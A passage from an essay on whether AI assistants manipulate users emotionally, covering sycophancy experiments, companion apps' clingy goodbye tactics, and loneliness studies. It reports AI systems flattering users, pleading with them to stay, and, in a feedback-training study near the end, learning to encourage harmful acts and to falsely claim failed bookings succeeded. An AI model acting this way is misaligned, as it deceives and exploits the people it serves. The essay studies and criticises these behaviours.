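Lists of features can also miss tactics that have the same effect as the listed ones. Suppose a developer forbids guilt appeals, false urgency and claims to be lonely, but still rewards long conversations. The assistant might start to break off in the middle of a story, or remark just as Maya is leaving that it has noticed something about her ex. Neither tactic is on the list. Byrnes mentions a related difficulty, "Nearest Unblocked Strategy", in which a system prevented from reaching a goal in one way takes the closest way still open to it. The developer banned guilt appeals because they stop users from leaving when they mean to, and people need to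 know that reason to see that unfinished stories should go on the list too.

Sceptics don't have to rely on a list alone. Cohen can ask whether the unfinished story operates Maya like a machine. Barnhill's questions include whether an influence undermines someone's self-control in some way not yet mentioned, and the unfinished story may well do so. Gibert has a general principle, though a right against unfinished stories is no easier to find than a right against pleas to stay. Each of these answers requires someone to judge the new case, and reasonable people may disagree. The need for judgement is tolerable when a person is reviewing a complaint, but it is a greater problem when a program checks thousands of replies against a fixed list of cues, because no one is there to notice what the list leaves out.

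## When comfort and praise respect a person's judgement

If influencing someone through feeling always bypasses their reason, reply A is suspect on the same grounds as replies B and C, and only reply D, which gives advice on sleep, is respectful. The defenders of the four views disagree about whether this is right. Pepp and colleagues treat bypassing as a mark of objectionable influence, Noggle and Barnhill ask whether the feeling is appropriate, and Buss doubts that anyone could choose without non-rational influences.

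### What bypassing reason could mean

On the strictest reading, an influence bypasses reason if it produces behaviour with no input from deliberation, as people imagine hypnosis does. The philosopher Eric Cave describes a related kind of influence that works on motives the person isn't conscious of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten tactics that Irving might use on Tonya, including charm, guilt, nagging and a threat to withdraw his friendship, and observes that none of them would bypass reason in this strict sense. Someone being guilt-tripped still deliberates, and so does Maya if she reads "I'll miss you" and decides to stay another half hour. A looser definition that required only that the person not notice the influence would still exclude guilt trips, because they are hard to miss.

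Joseph Raz writes that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On a looser reading, if every non-rational influence perverts a decision, most consolation and much moral teaching would count as manipulation. For example, a parent who asks a child how she would feel if someone took her toy is appealing to the child's feelings, as people often do when they invoke the Golden Rule.

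One could instead count reasonable emotions as part of reason. Someone who smells gas and feels no fear is missing something important, and a neighbour who frightens him into leaving the house helps him see it. On this view, appeals to emotion are not suspect in themselves. But we still have to say which appeals are manipulative, and the encyclopedia points out that this is close to the question the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer.

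Jason Hanna also connects manipulation to reason, but he doesn't require that it bypass reason. He suggests that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. This leaves room for comfort that improves deliberation. But it also leaves open what counts as worse, and people have different kinds of reasons that can conflict, as when Maya has a reason to sleep at 1 a.m. and a reason to want company.

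### Feelings that fit the facts

The most promising answer is that an appeal to emotion is fair when the emotion fits the facts and bears on the decision. The first condition comes from Noggle's and Barnhill's ideals for emotion. An alarm company that exaggerates the number of burglaries violates it, because the fear it arouses is relevant to buying an alarm but doesn't fit the facts. The second condition is needed to rule out cases like a car salesman who gets a customer talking about her late mother. Her grief fits the facts but has nothing to do with the car.

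Reply B fails the first condition. Reluctance to leave a lonely friend does bear on whether to leave, but the assistant probably isn't lonely.

The standard for an unplanned reply has to come from the facts, because nobody formed an opinion about what Maya ought to feel. It can't come from the speaker's feelings either. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes conditions for democratic persuasion that rule out appeals to emotions the persuader doesn't share. Those conditions would forbid an AI system that feels nothing from appealing to anyone's fear, even the fear of someone who has smelled gas.

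Grief is the easiest case. Suppose a woman's father died in hospital while she was asleep at home, and she tells an assistant that she should have been there. Her sorrow fits what happened, but her guilt fits less well if nobody could have known that he would die that night. An assistant that gently says so brings her guilt closer to the facts and leaves her sorrow as it is. The second condition doesn't apply, because she isn't deciding anything. The test is also coarse, because no particular amount of sorrow is correct. We can use it to rule out a clear misfit, such as telling her that her father would have lived if she had stayed, but not to choose between two decent ways of consoling her.

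Encouragement before an exam is harder to judge, because confidence can improve a student's chance of passing. Suppose she has passed seven of ten practice papers, and feeling calm would raise her chance of passing the real one from 70% to 75%. If an assistant tells her that her chance is 75%, the claim becomes accurate once she believes it. "You can't possibly fail" is still a large exaggeration. A week before the exam, that false confidence can affect whether she revises. At the door of the exam hall, the same exaggeration is close to harmless because she has almost nothing left to decide.

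An assistant may comfort someone during a panic attack without giving any reason to feel safe. A man wakes with a racing heart, convinced that he is dying, and the assistant has him breathe out slowly and count backwards from fifty. Counting is no evidence that he is safe, so the exercise bypasses reason even on a fairly strict reading. Yet his fear doesn't fit the facts, he can hardly weigh evidence until it subsides, and he would probably be grateful afterwards. Comforting someone without giving reasons seems acceptable when it brings their feelings closer to the facts and leaves them better able to judge. But if the man is having a heart attack, his fear fits the facts and bears on whether to call an ambulance, and soothing him could kill him. Because the assistant can't examine him, it should ask about chest pain and tell him when to call for help before starting the exercise.

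### What clinicians do with feelings

Therapists face this problem every day, and one of their techniques, validation, separates a feeling from the belief behind it. The therapist tells a person that their response makes sense given their life and situation. NHS Scotland gives the example of Bill, whose friend didn't call as promised. Bill felt let down and angry, decided that his friend no longer liked him, and concluded that only hurting himself would calm him. A therapist can acknowledge that Bill's feeling of rejection is valid without agreeing that his friend dislikes him or that he needs to hurt himself.

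Dialectical behaviour therapy, developed for people with very intense emotions, pairs validation with a skill called "check the facts". *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* describes the habit this skill is meant to correct, which is thinking "If I am angry, he must have done something wrong". The patient learns to accept that the anger is real and to check whether the accusation is true. *The who and what of validation* sets out the theory that validation makes a painful emotion less intense, so that the person can then learn to manage it. It adds that researchers have done little to establish how or why validation works.

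Validation also differs from reassurance. NHS Scotland warns that patients often find inappropriate reassurance, or a premature focus on the positive, particularly invalidating. By this standard, the promise that Maya's ex will return may not even be good comfort.

Motivational interviewing comes closer to manipulation, because the counsellor wants a particular result. The method draws out a person's own motives for a change, such as giving up smoking or taking a medicine. Suppose a man says that drinking is the only thing that relaxes him, but also that he hates how he treats his children afterwards. The counsellor listens for remarks like the second, reflects them back and asks him to say more. The man's regret is his own, fits the facts and bears on his decision, but the counsellor has chosen which of his feelings to amplify.

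*Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* reports an objection by Black and Forsberg that selective reinforcement in motivational interviewing may distort a decision by playing down good reasons on the other side. One reply is that the method often fails even when skilled practitioners use it, which suggests that it works only when the person already has the motive. According to the article, this is some support but not proof, because some people's resistance doesn't show that nobody was manipulated. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* warns that counsellors who use the method merely to get clients moving in a chosen direction may reduce it to a set of manipulations. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed the method, argued strongly against using it that way.

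The method is acceptable partly because of conditions outside the conversation. *From Persuasion to Partnership* (2026), on its use by vets, discusses informed consent, competence, staying within one's scope of practice, and regularly examining one's own influence. A client who comes to a clinic to stop drinking has agreed on a goal, and can usually complain to a supervisor or a professional body if the counsellor pushes too hard.

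Maya's assistant has few of these safeguards. She never agreed to let it steer her towards anything. Its scope has no limits, since it also writes spreadsheet formulas. A therapist who gave Bill bad advice might find out at the next appointment, whereas an assistant may never learn what happened after Maya closed the app. According to the vets' article, the central ethical question is how consciously someone exercises influence and to what ends. If the influence comes from a habit that training produced by accident, nobody exercises that influence consciously. Maya's friends have no licence or supervisor either, but they have known her for years and have to live with the results of what they tell her.

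### Approval, condemnation and the missing middle

Experiments on sycophancy show what happens when an AI system endorses the belief along with the feeling. The best known are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which first measured how readily 11 models approved of what users had done. On requests for personal advice, the models approved 48% more often than people did. The paper also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. The forum had found the poster in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

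Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effect of such approval. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends in some other way. The table compares the ratings of people who received approval with those of the other participants.

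| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Yet participants rated the quality of the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher, trusted the system that gave them 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions.

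A friendly style alone had no detectable effect on how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain their effect.

The size of these effects is hard to interpret because the live chat experiment compared approval with condemnation. An earlier version of the paper, released by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) under the same title, gives the instructions for the chat. One system was to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the gap may be due to condemnation making people feel worse about themselves, rather than approval making them feel better. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition,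 and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral system, which offered several perspectives without taking a side. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic system made people no more likely to blame the other party in a conflict, and no worse at taking that person's perspective, than one with the neutral system. In a separate three-week study, sycophancy made no difference to intellectual humility, though it did make people less satisfied with their social lives. These results don't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blaming someone else isn't the same as feeling in the right, but they suggest that much of the harm in a single conversation depends on what reply the person would have received instead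 of the flattering one.

People who talk to an AI system about a decision might otherwise have talked to no one. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, dividing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI system or went straight to their decision. The system was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it moved people away from their leanings and brought opposite camps closer by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would drive the camps apart.

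Their explanation is that the advice contained enough new information to outweigh the flattery. On tasks with a correct answer, the advice improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. When they instructed the system to flatter more, the benefit shrank, and participants found the system less useful and less enjoyable. So people don't always want more agreement. But investing money isn't much like a quarrel with one's sister. In a quarrel, the other person has most of the facts that would correct a mistaken view, and the assistant has heard only one side.

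People may also want different things from the conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system on a personal problem, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

People are also poor at noticing sycophancy, even in tasks that involve little emotion. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on machine-learning problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. One participant blamed their own uninformed questions for doing worse with the more sycophantic chatbot. Another rated the less sycophantic chatbot as unreliable after it told them that their mistaken theory was wrong.

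### Acknowledging a feeling while questioning a belief

Developers might respond by making their assistants colder. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) show in *FIGS* that reducing sycophancy can make models worse at acknowledging what a user is going through. They had a simulated user put pressure on eight recent models over five exchanges, and scored sycophancy separately from coldness, meaning a failure to give that acknowledgement. With ordinary instructions, the models were sycophantic in between 26% and 64% of the scenarios designed to test for it, but seven of the eight were rarely cold. An instruction to prioritise accuracy made every model less sycophantic but colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64% to 7%, while its coldness rate rose from 5.5% to 42%.

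A third set of instructions, to be accurate and also recognise the user's feelings, reduced the same model's sycophancy to 25% with almost no coldness. The users were simulated, an AI judge did the scoring, and the researchers had tuned these instructions to their own criteria. Still, the result suggests that an assistant can be much more honest without being unkind. It also matches what therapists say about validation.

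Asking a model to act like a friend may have the opposite effect. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), models playing a friend endorsed users' views more, mainly by agreeing with how users interpreted events and whom they blamed. Their language did not reliably become more emotional. A reply can thus sound calm and still strengthen a distressing belief. Sometimes the agreement is deserved, as when someone has been treated unfairly.

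The trial closest to Maya's situation tested a chatbot that challenges people. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, recruited 254 adults who had been through a break-up. About half had a single conversation of around 20 minutes with a chatbot called *overit*, and the others only filled in surveys. The chatbot asked what had happened, looked for a belief such as "I'll never find love again", went through the evidence for and against it, and helped the person consider other explanations. A model told to both validate and challenge tends to end up just validating, so the designers used two separate model calls, one to write the replies and one to check whether the belief had been challenged yet.

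A week later, distress had fallen by an average of 9.2 points among participants who used the chatbot and 3.7 points among the others, from a starting level of about 35. This is a fairly large effect (0.70 standard deviations). After a month the gap had shrunk to 2.6 points. A third of the participants dropped out before the first follow-up, and the comparison group had nobody to talk to, so some of the benefit may have come from attention alone. The average participant had also separated nearly 18 months earlier, while Maya's partner has only just left. Even so, the trial doesn't support the idea that people in distress can tolerate only agreement.

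Gentler support can also help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which Flourish, an app built to give science-based support, improved people's mood and sense of belonging and reduced their loneliness. These outcomes measure how people felt and provide little evidence of how well they judged their situations.

### Replies A, C and D

Reply A passes the test of fit. Maya's partner has left her, so kindness is appropriate, and the suggestion that she ring her sister concerns what she does tomorrow. The reply contains no opinion about her ex or her friends. The suggestion could still backfire if her sister has been unkind about the break-up, so the assistant should make it only if Maya has spoken well of her sister.

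Reply C arouses hope and suspicion. Both feelings affect what Maya will do next, and nothing the assistant knows supports either. Pulipaka and colleagues check for sycophancy by deleting the claim the user wanted to hear and seeing what is left. Without the promise about her ex and the remark about her friends, nothing is left of reply C. A therapist might say that of course Maya hopes he will come back, and that it must hurt when her friends seem impatient. This acknowledges the same two feelings but leaves her to find out whether the beliefs behind them are true.

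Respecting someone's judgement takes more than keeping away from their feelings, which Reply D does best. It doesn't mislead or pressure her, but the assistant could have sent it to anyone who couldn't sleep. Pulipaka and colleagues would count that as a serious failure to acknowledge what she shared. It isn't manipulation, since it hardly influences her. One sentence about the break-up before the advice would fix most of this, and if the theory behind validation is right, it would also make her more likely to take the advice in.

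Maya might not rank the replies this way, and at 1 a.m. she may well find reply C the kindest of the three. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies that ranged from unsupportive to extremely flattering. Replies generally stopped seeming warmer once the validation became excessive. The exception was personal conflict within relationships, where the most flattering replies seemed warmer again.

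## Vulnerable users, dependence and hidden influence

The break-up and the late hour make Maya easier to comfort, but also easier to mislead or keep in conversation. Many people turn to an assistant because they are struggling, so it can't avoid influencing vulnerable people unless it refuses to talk to them. It can meet their needs without exploiting them, but the difference isn't always easy to see.

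### Answering a need and playing on it

Joel Rudinow defines manipulation as deceiving someone or playing on a supposed weakness. Loneliness can be such a weakness, but anyone who comforts a lonely person also responds to her loneliness. Similarly, a landlord who rents a room to a woman fleeing her husband meets a need. He exploits that need only if he uses it to get something she would otherwise refuse, such as double the rent because she has nowhere else to go.

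Reply B resembles the higher rent. Maya has said she should go to bed, and the plea uses her wish for company to get another half hour from her. Reply A responds to the same wish by suggesting that she call her sister, and asks nothing of her in return.

Rudinow's word "supposed" implies a manipulator who supposes something, but nobody supposed anything about Maya. A developer can still find out whether a habit plays on loneliness by comparing users. If the plea adds two minutes to contented people's conversations and forty to lonely people's, most of its effect depends on loneliness. That alone doesn't show exploitation, because a warm good night also helps lonely people more. The developer would also have to check whether the extra forty minutes leave people less lonely the next day or only short of sleep.

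The philosopher Patricia Greenspan suggested in 2003 that when manipulation is wrong, it is often because it violates the terms of a relationship, and these terms vary. Maya's friend can say "Don't go yet" at the end of a phone call, but a night nurse shouldn't say it to a patient who wants to sleep, because protecting that sleep is part of her job.

The terms between Maya and a general assistant, which she also uses for spreadsheets, are hard to define. On companion apps, some users have asked for drama. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, found romantic role-play in 68% of the chat sessions that Character.AI users donated to them. Such a user may have wanted a story with a possessive lover who bars the door. The same line breaks the terms if the user has stopped role-playing and really means to leave, and a model may not be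 able to tell the difference.

In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Arianna Manzini and colleagues examine which relationships with AI assistants are appropriate. They start from values that characterise good relationships between people, including benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. Two of the risks they describe are relevant to Maya. An assistant may exploit her emotional dependence, as reply B would if she had come to rely on the assistant. She may also come to depend on a product whose developer has made no adequate commitment to her needs, which can harm her even if the assistant never says anything manipulative. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that users described reactions resembling grief when the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play.

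### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

That paper is mainly about farewells. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. They did in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. Users said goodbye in more than half of the longest conversations, so the people who say goodbye are often the most involved.

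The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. The apps were real, but the users weren't. OpenAI's GPT-4o played a person making casual conversation, and after four exchanges the researchers had it send a stock goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The percentages give each tactic's share of the manipulative replies, and they add up to more than 100, presumably because some replies combined tactics:

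- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon (34%)
- implying that leaving will hurt the chatbot (21%)
- pressing the user for an answer (20%)
- hinting at something the user will miss (16%)
- writing as if the user can't leave without permission, for example by grabbing an arm (13%)
- carrying on as if the user hadn't said goodbye (3%).

PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, used none.

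Some reports of the study give an overall figure of 37% and others 43%. The latest version of the paper has 37.4%, which is 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The 43% seems to come from an earlier version, and the current closing discussion still has the phrase "nearly half", which fits 43% better. Leaving out both Flourish and Chai also gives 43% from the current counts (347 of 800), which may be how the older figure arose.

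### How long the pleas kept people

Three experiments with 3,458 participants in all tested how such replies affect people. (The abstract counts four experiments.) The researchers preregistered them, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye, as instructed. Jessie either wished them a calm and peaceful day or used one of five tactics. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

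In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on an imaginary app and rated, among other things, how much they would want to stop using it. The table combines the two.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Inclination to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "One more thing" before you go | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
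| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Harvard University's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) has all six tactics prolonging the conversation, but the experiment covered only these five.

The paper's main result is that manipulative farewells raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, but even the most effective one got people to send just three or four more messages and stay for about a minute and a half. The plea closest to reply B kept them for 42 seconds, and the experiment found nothing like Maya staying up until three.

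De Freitas and colleagues measured four feelings that might explain why people stayed. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves. Guilt explained none of the extra messages either, although two of the tactics look designed to produce it. The researchers expected this because guilt usually needs an established relationship, and participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might respond differently.

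The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, so much of the extra engagement was people saying goodbye again. After the plea "I need you", 54% of the people who wrote back were polite and 21% pushed back.

Two features of the experiment make its results harder to apply to Maya. First, the neutral farewell closed the conversation, while every tactic gave people something to answer. A harmless question about their plans for tomorrow might also have kept them talking, but the experiment didn't test this. Second, participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so the pleas weren't keeping anyone from going to bed.

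A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so curiosity, at least, doesn't need a bond to be effective. This tactic kept people in the conversation longest and was one of only two that didn't make them more inclined to quit the service. A company that tracked engagement and cancellations would have good reason to keep it, and a program that chose farewells by those two measures would select it too.

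### Whether anyone designed the farewells

De Freitas and colleagues hypothesised that companies embed these tactics because subscriptions and advertising earn more from people who stay. The audit is consistent with this, but it recorded only what the apps wrote. The paper leaves open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' instructions to the model or an unexpected effect of fine-tuning, and whether the designers know how common it is.

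The clingy lines may not have the same explanation on all five apps. On Character.ai, users create the characters, and the researchers picked popular ones at random. A clingy line there could come from a persona that another user wrote, from a model trained on text with many such lines, or from training that rewarded long chats. A person might well also say "You're leaving already?" if someone left after four messages.

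Flourish shows that a companion app can do without these tactics, but its makers' good intentions may not be the reason. It differs from the other apps in its purpose, its instructions and perhaps its underlying model. To find the cause, someone would have to test a single model, changing its purpose and instructions one at a time, or read the companies' instructions and test records.

Even if an app's pleading when users say goodbye began as an accident, a firm that has read about it and leaves the app unchanged can no longer call it unforeseen.

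### What is hidden from someone who knows it is a machine

In an influential 2019 account, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy means influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The account fits framing effects well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die, and few would notice that the wording had influenced them.

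It seems better to treat hidden influence as one kind of manipulation among others, and to ask what, if anything, is hidden from Maya, than to assume that all manipulation is hidden. The usual counterexamples to that assumption are nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Radim Belohrad defends it by saying that the manipulator's intent is what must be hidden, but a nagging teenager hides neither the pressure nor what he wants.

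She knows she is talking to a machine. The participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments also knew, and every tactic still kept them talking longer. The disclosure that a law can require, that a chatbot is a chatbot, evidently doesn't stop people from answering a plea politely.

How the reply works on her isn't well hidden either, since "I'll miss you" is plainly a plea, just as "one more thing" is a cliffhanger. Recognising such tactics may help against only some of them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary for a talk, reports that people who perceive manipulative intent are less moved by curiosity. There is no similar result for politeness or guilt.

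The company's commercial interest is better hidden. Most people suspect that app companies want their attention, but Maya can't tell whether this app's developer rewarded long conversations. Alan Strudler suggests that changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events counts as manipulation if it works only because the person is unaware of that chain. Researchers could test whether the plea depends on this kind of ignorance by telling half of a group of volunteers that the company earns more when they stay, then checking whether the plea still keeps those volunteers in the conversation.

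How the habit arose is the most thoroughly hidden, since even the developer may not know. Susser and his co-authors write of "imposing" a hidden influence, which suggests that someone does the hiding. Without that condition, almost every sentence a language model writes has a history hidden from its reader. Replies A and B then both count as hidden influence, so the account can't be used to tell them apart.

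Strudler's idea suggests a solution, which is to ask how Maya would react if she learned why each reply had become common. If she learned that reply A had become common because people who received it slept better, she would have no reason to mind, and it would comfort her as before. If she learned that reply B had become common because people found it hard to get away, she might well close the app. On this test, an influence is objectionably hidden only if knowing the truth about it would weaken it. Reply B therefore counts as hidden whether or not anyone concealed anything. The test misses some guilt trips, and it may flag some harmless influences, since a joke also works less well on someone who knows how it was tested.

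### Comfort in the short run

A plea at bedtime takes up a minute or a night of Maya's time. The effects of talking to an assistant for weeks or months could matter much more, and they could be good.

The best evidence of benefit concerns short conversations. Moen's article *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), published on the website of an app called Veisund, summarises experiments in which a short session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. De Freitas and colleagues, whose farewell study is unfavourable to the apps, found in earlier work with Stefano Puntoni that companions can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. Even temporary relief is worth having for someone awake at 1 a.m. with nobody to call.

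SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with less encouraging results. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues assigned nearly 300 first-semester university students to text a fellow student they didn't know, to chat daily with a supportive AI companion, or to write one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became measurably less lonely, and the companion did no better than the journal.

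The two results are compatible, because a chat may ease someone's loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely they are from week to week. The student at the other end of the phone could also become a friend. But Maya has no willing stranger to talk to at 1 a.m., and for people in her position the comparison with a journal matters more. It suggests that the companion did them little lasting good and no measurable harm.

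### Heavy use and loneliness

Many studies find that people who use chatbots heavily are lonelier, but lonely people may simply use chatbots more. Even a randomised trial can leave this open. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. These assigned differences had small effects at most. More clearly, people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Because participants decided how long to talk, that pattern is a correlation. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

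*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (Zhang and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) is a cross-sectional study of 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. The figures here come from the preprint. Only 12% named companionship as their main reason for using the platform, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as friend or partner. People who used the platform more intensively reported higher well-being. However, people who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than others who used it just as intensively, and the gap was wider among heavy users and among those who confided more.

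Companionship from a chatbot may make people worse off, or unhappy people may be more likely to seek it. Consistent with the second explanation, people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and conversations in which users confided a great deal often concerned distress or suicidal thoughts. But data from a single point in time can't separate the two explanations. The positive link between heavy use and well-being calls for the same caution, because the measure of intensity included pride in using the chatbots, and the link disappeared in the analysis of donated chats.

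In the preprint, more intense chatbot use overall goes with better well-being, especially among people with small social networks, although Stanford University (2026) summarised the study as linking intense use to poor well-being in that group. The coefficient linking intensity to well-being is 0.25 for someone with an average-sized network, and it falls by 0.11 for each standard deviation increase in network size. It is therefore about 0.36 for someone whose network is one standard deviation below average and 0.14 for someone one standard deviation above. When people used the chatbot for companionship, network size made no detectable difference to the link with well-being. This evidence suggests that isolated people are more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, but it doesn't show that doing so is linked to worse well-being for them than for others.

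Following people over time helps show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonelier people turned to chatbots for company, and those who did so tended to become lonelier. This suggests that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, though something else, such as a bereavement or an illness, could still cause both.

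Yutong Zhang and several of the same co-authors also surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). How much people had used chatbots at the start didn't directly predict their later well-being. People who were still heavily engaged a year later had lower well-being, and most of that difference was associated with spending less time with others in person. The indirect link from early use to later well-being was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

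Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, in which chatbots take up time that would have gone to people. But they measured time with people only in the second survey, along with well-being and current chatbot use. Someone whose friends had moved away would show the same pattern without any displacement. They also lost 63% of the original participants, mostly people who had left the recruitment platform, and statistical corrections can only partly make up for that.

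### What happened when people stopped

The strongest causal evidence comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day and enforced this with a browser extension. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and the difference was 0.16 two weeks after people were free to use AI again. The two-week group also saw more people in person, but their mood and general well-being didn't change relative to the one-day group.

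The effects are small, and participants knew which group they were in. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). But participants didn't choose how long to abstain, so loneliness can't explain who was asked to abstain longer.

The result is surprising because 84% of participants had used AI mainly for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that during the two weeks they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have asked AI for. Even practical uses of AI may replace contact with other people, such as when someone gets a recipe from ChatGPT instead of ringing her mother.

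If that is the explanation, an assistant can make people slightly lonelier without pleading, flattering or even mentioning feelings. Reply D could do it as easily as reply B, by giving Maya advice on sleep that she might otherwise have got from her sister. This harm matters to anyone designing an assistant, but it would be odd to call it manipulation. A rise in loneliness among a product's users is therefore poor evidence that the product manipulates them, and removing every manipulative cue might leave much of the loneliness in place.

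### How far people become dependent

A person is emotionally dependent on an AI system if they rely on it for comfort and either find it hard to cut back or let it displace other sources of support. Heavy use alone doesn't show dependence. A widow who talks to an AI companion every evening isn't dependent in this sense if she sees her friends as often as before and could stop if she wanted to.

Heavy users may not be dependent. Of the 439 Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached a second time, 108 had stopped using it. People who had come mainly for companionship were no less likely than others to have stopped. Intensive users were more likely to have continued, but they may have found it hard to stop or may just have liked it.

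In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 81% of the people who completed the two weeks without AI followed the rules throughout, for a bonus of $80, so most of them could evidently do without it. But they had used AI mainly for work, and the researchers admitted only people willing to give it up for $40 a week, which excluded anyone too attached to a companion to accept that offer.

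## Whether training produces manipulation that nobody planned, and whether tests can find it

Companion apps send pleading messages when people say goodbye, but an audit of those messages can't show whether training produced them. A more direct test is to take a model that behaves well, reward it for winning approval, and see what it learns.

### A model that learned whom to encourage

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. A second language model played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the assistant to write more of what had earned approval, collected new conversations with the updated assistant, and repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising.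 They did this for four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style talks, users wanted to do something harmful and approved of replies that supported them. The assistant learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- In travel bookings, the booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and they disliked hearing about it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to put them off the trip.
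- When users asked whether to try something risky, such as smoking, the assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them tried it.
- On political questions, the assistant learned to agree with users however extreme their views were.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, though the original model had behaved well almost everywhere. The training method could use only random variation in the model's replies, as in the invented example of how reply B might spread.

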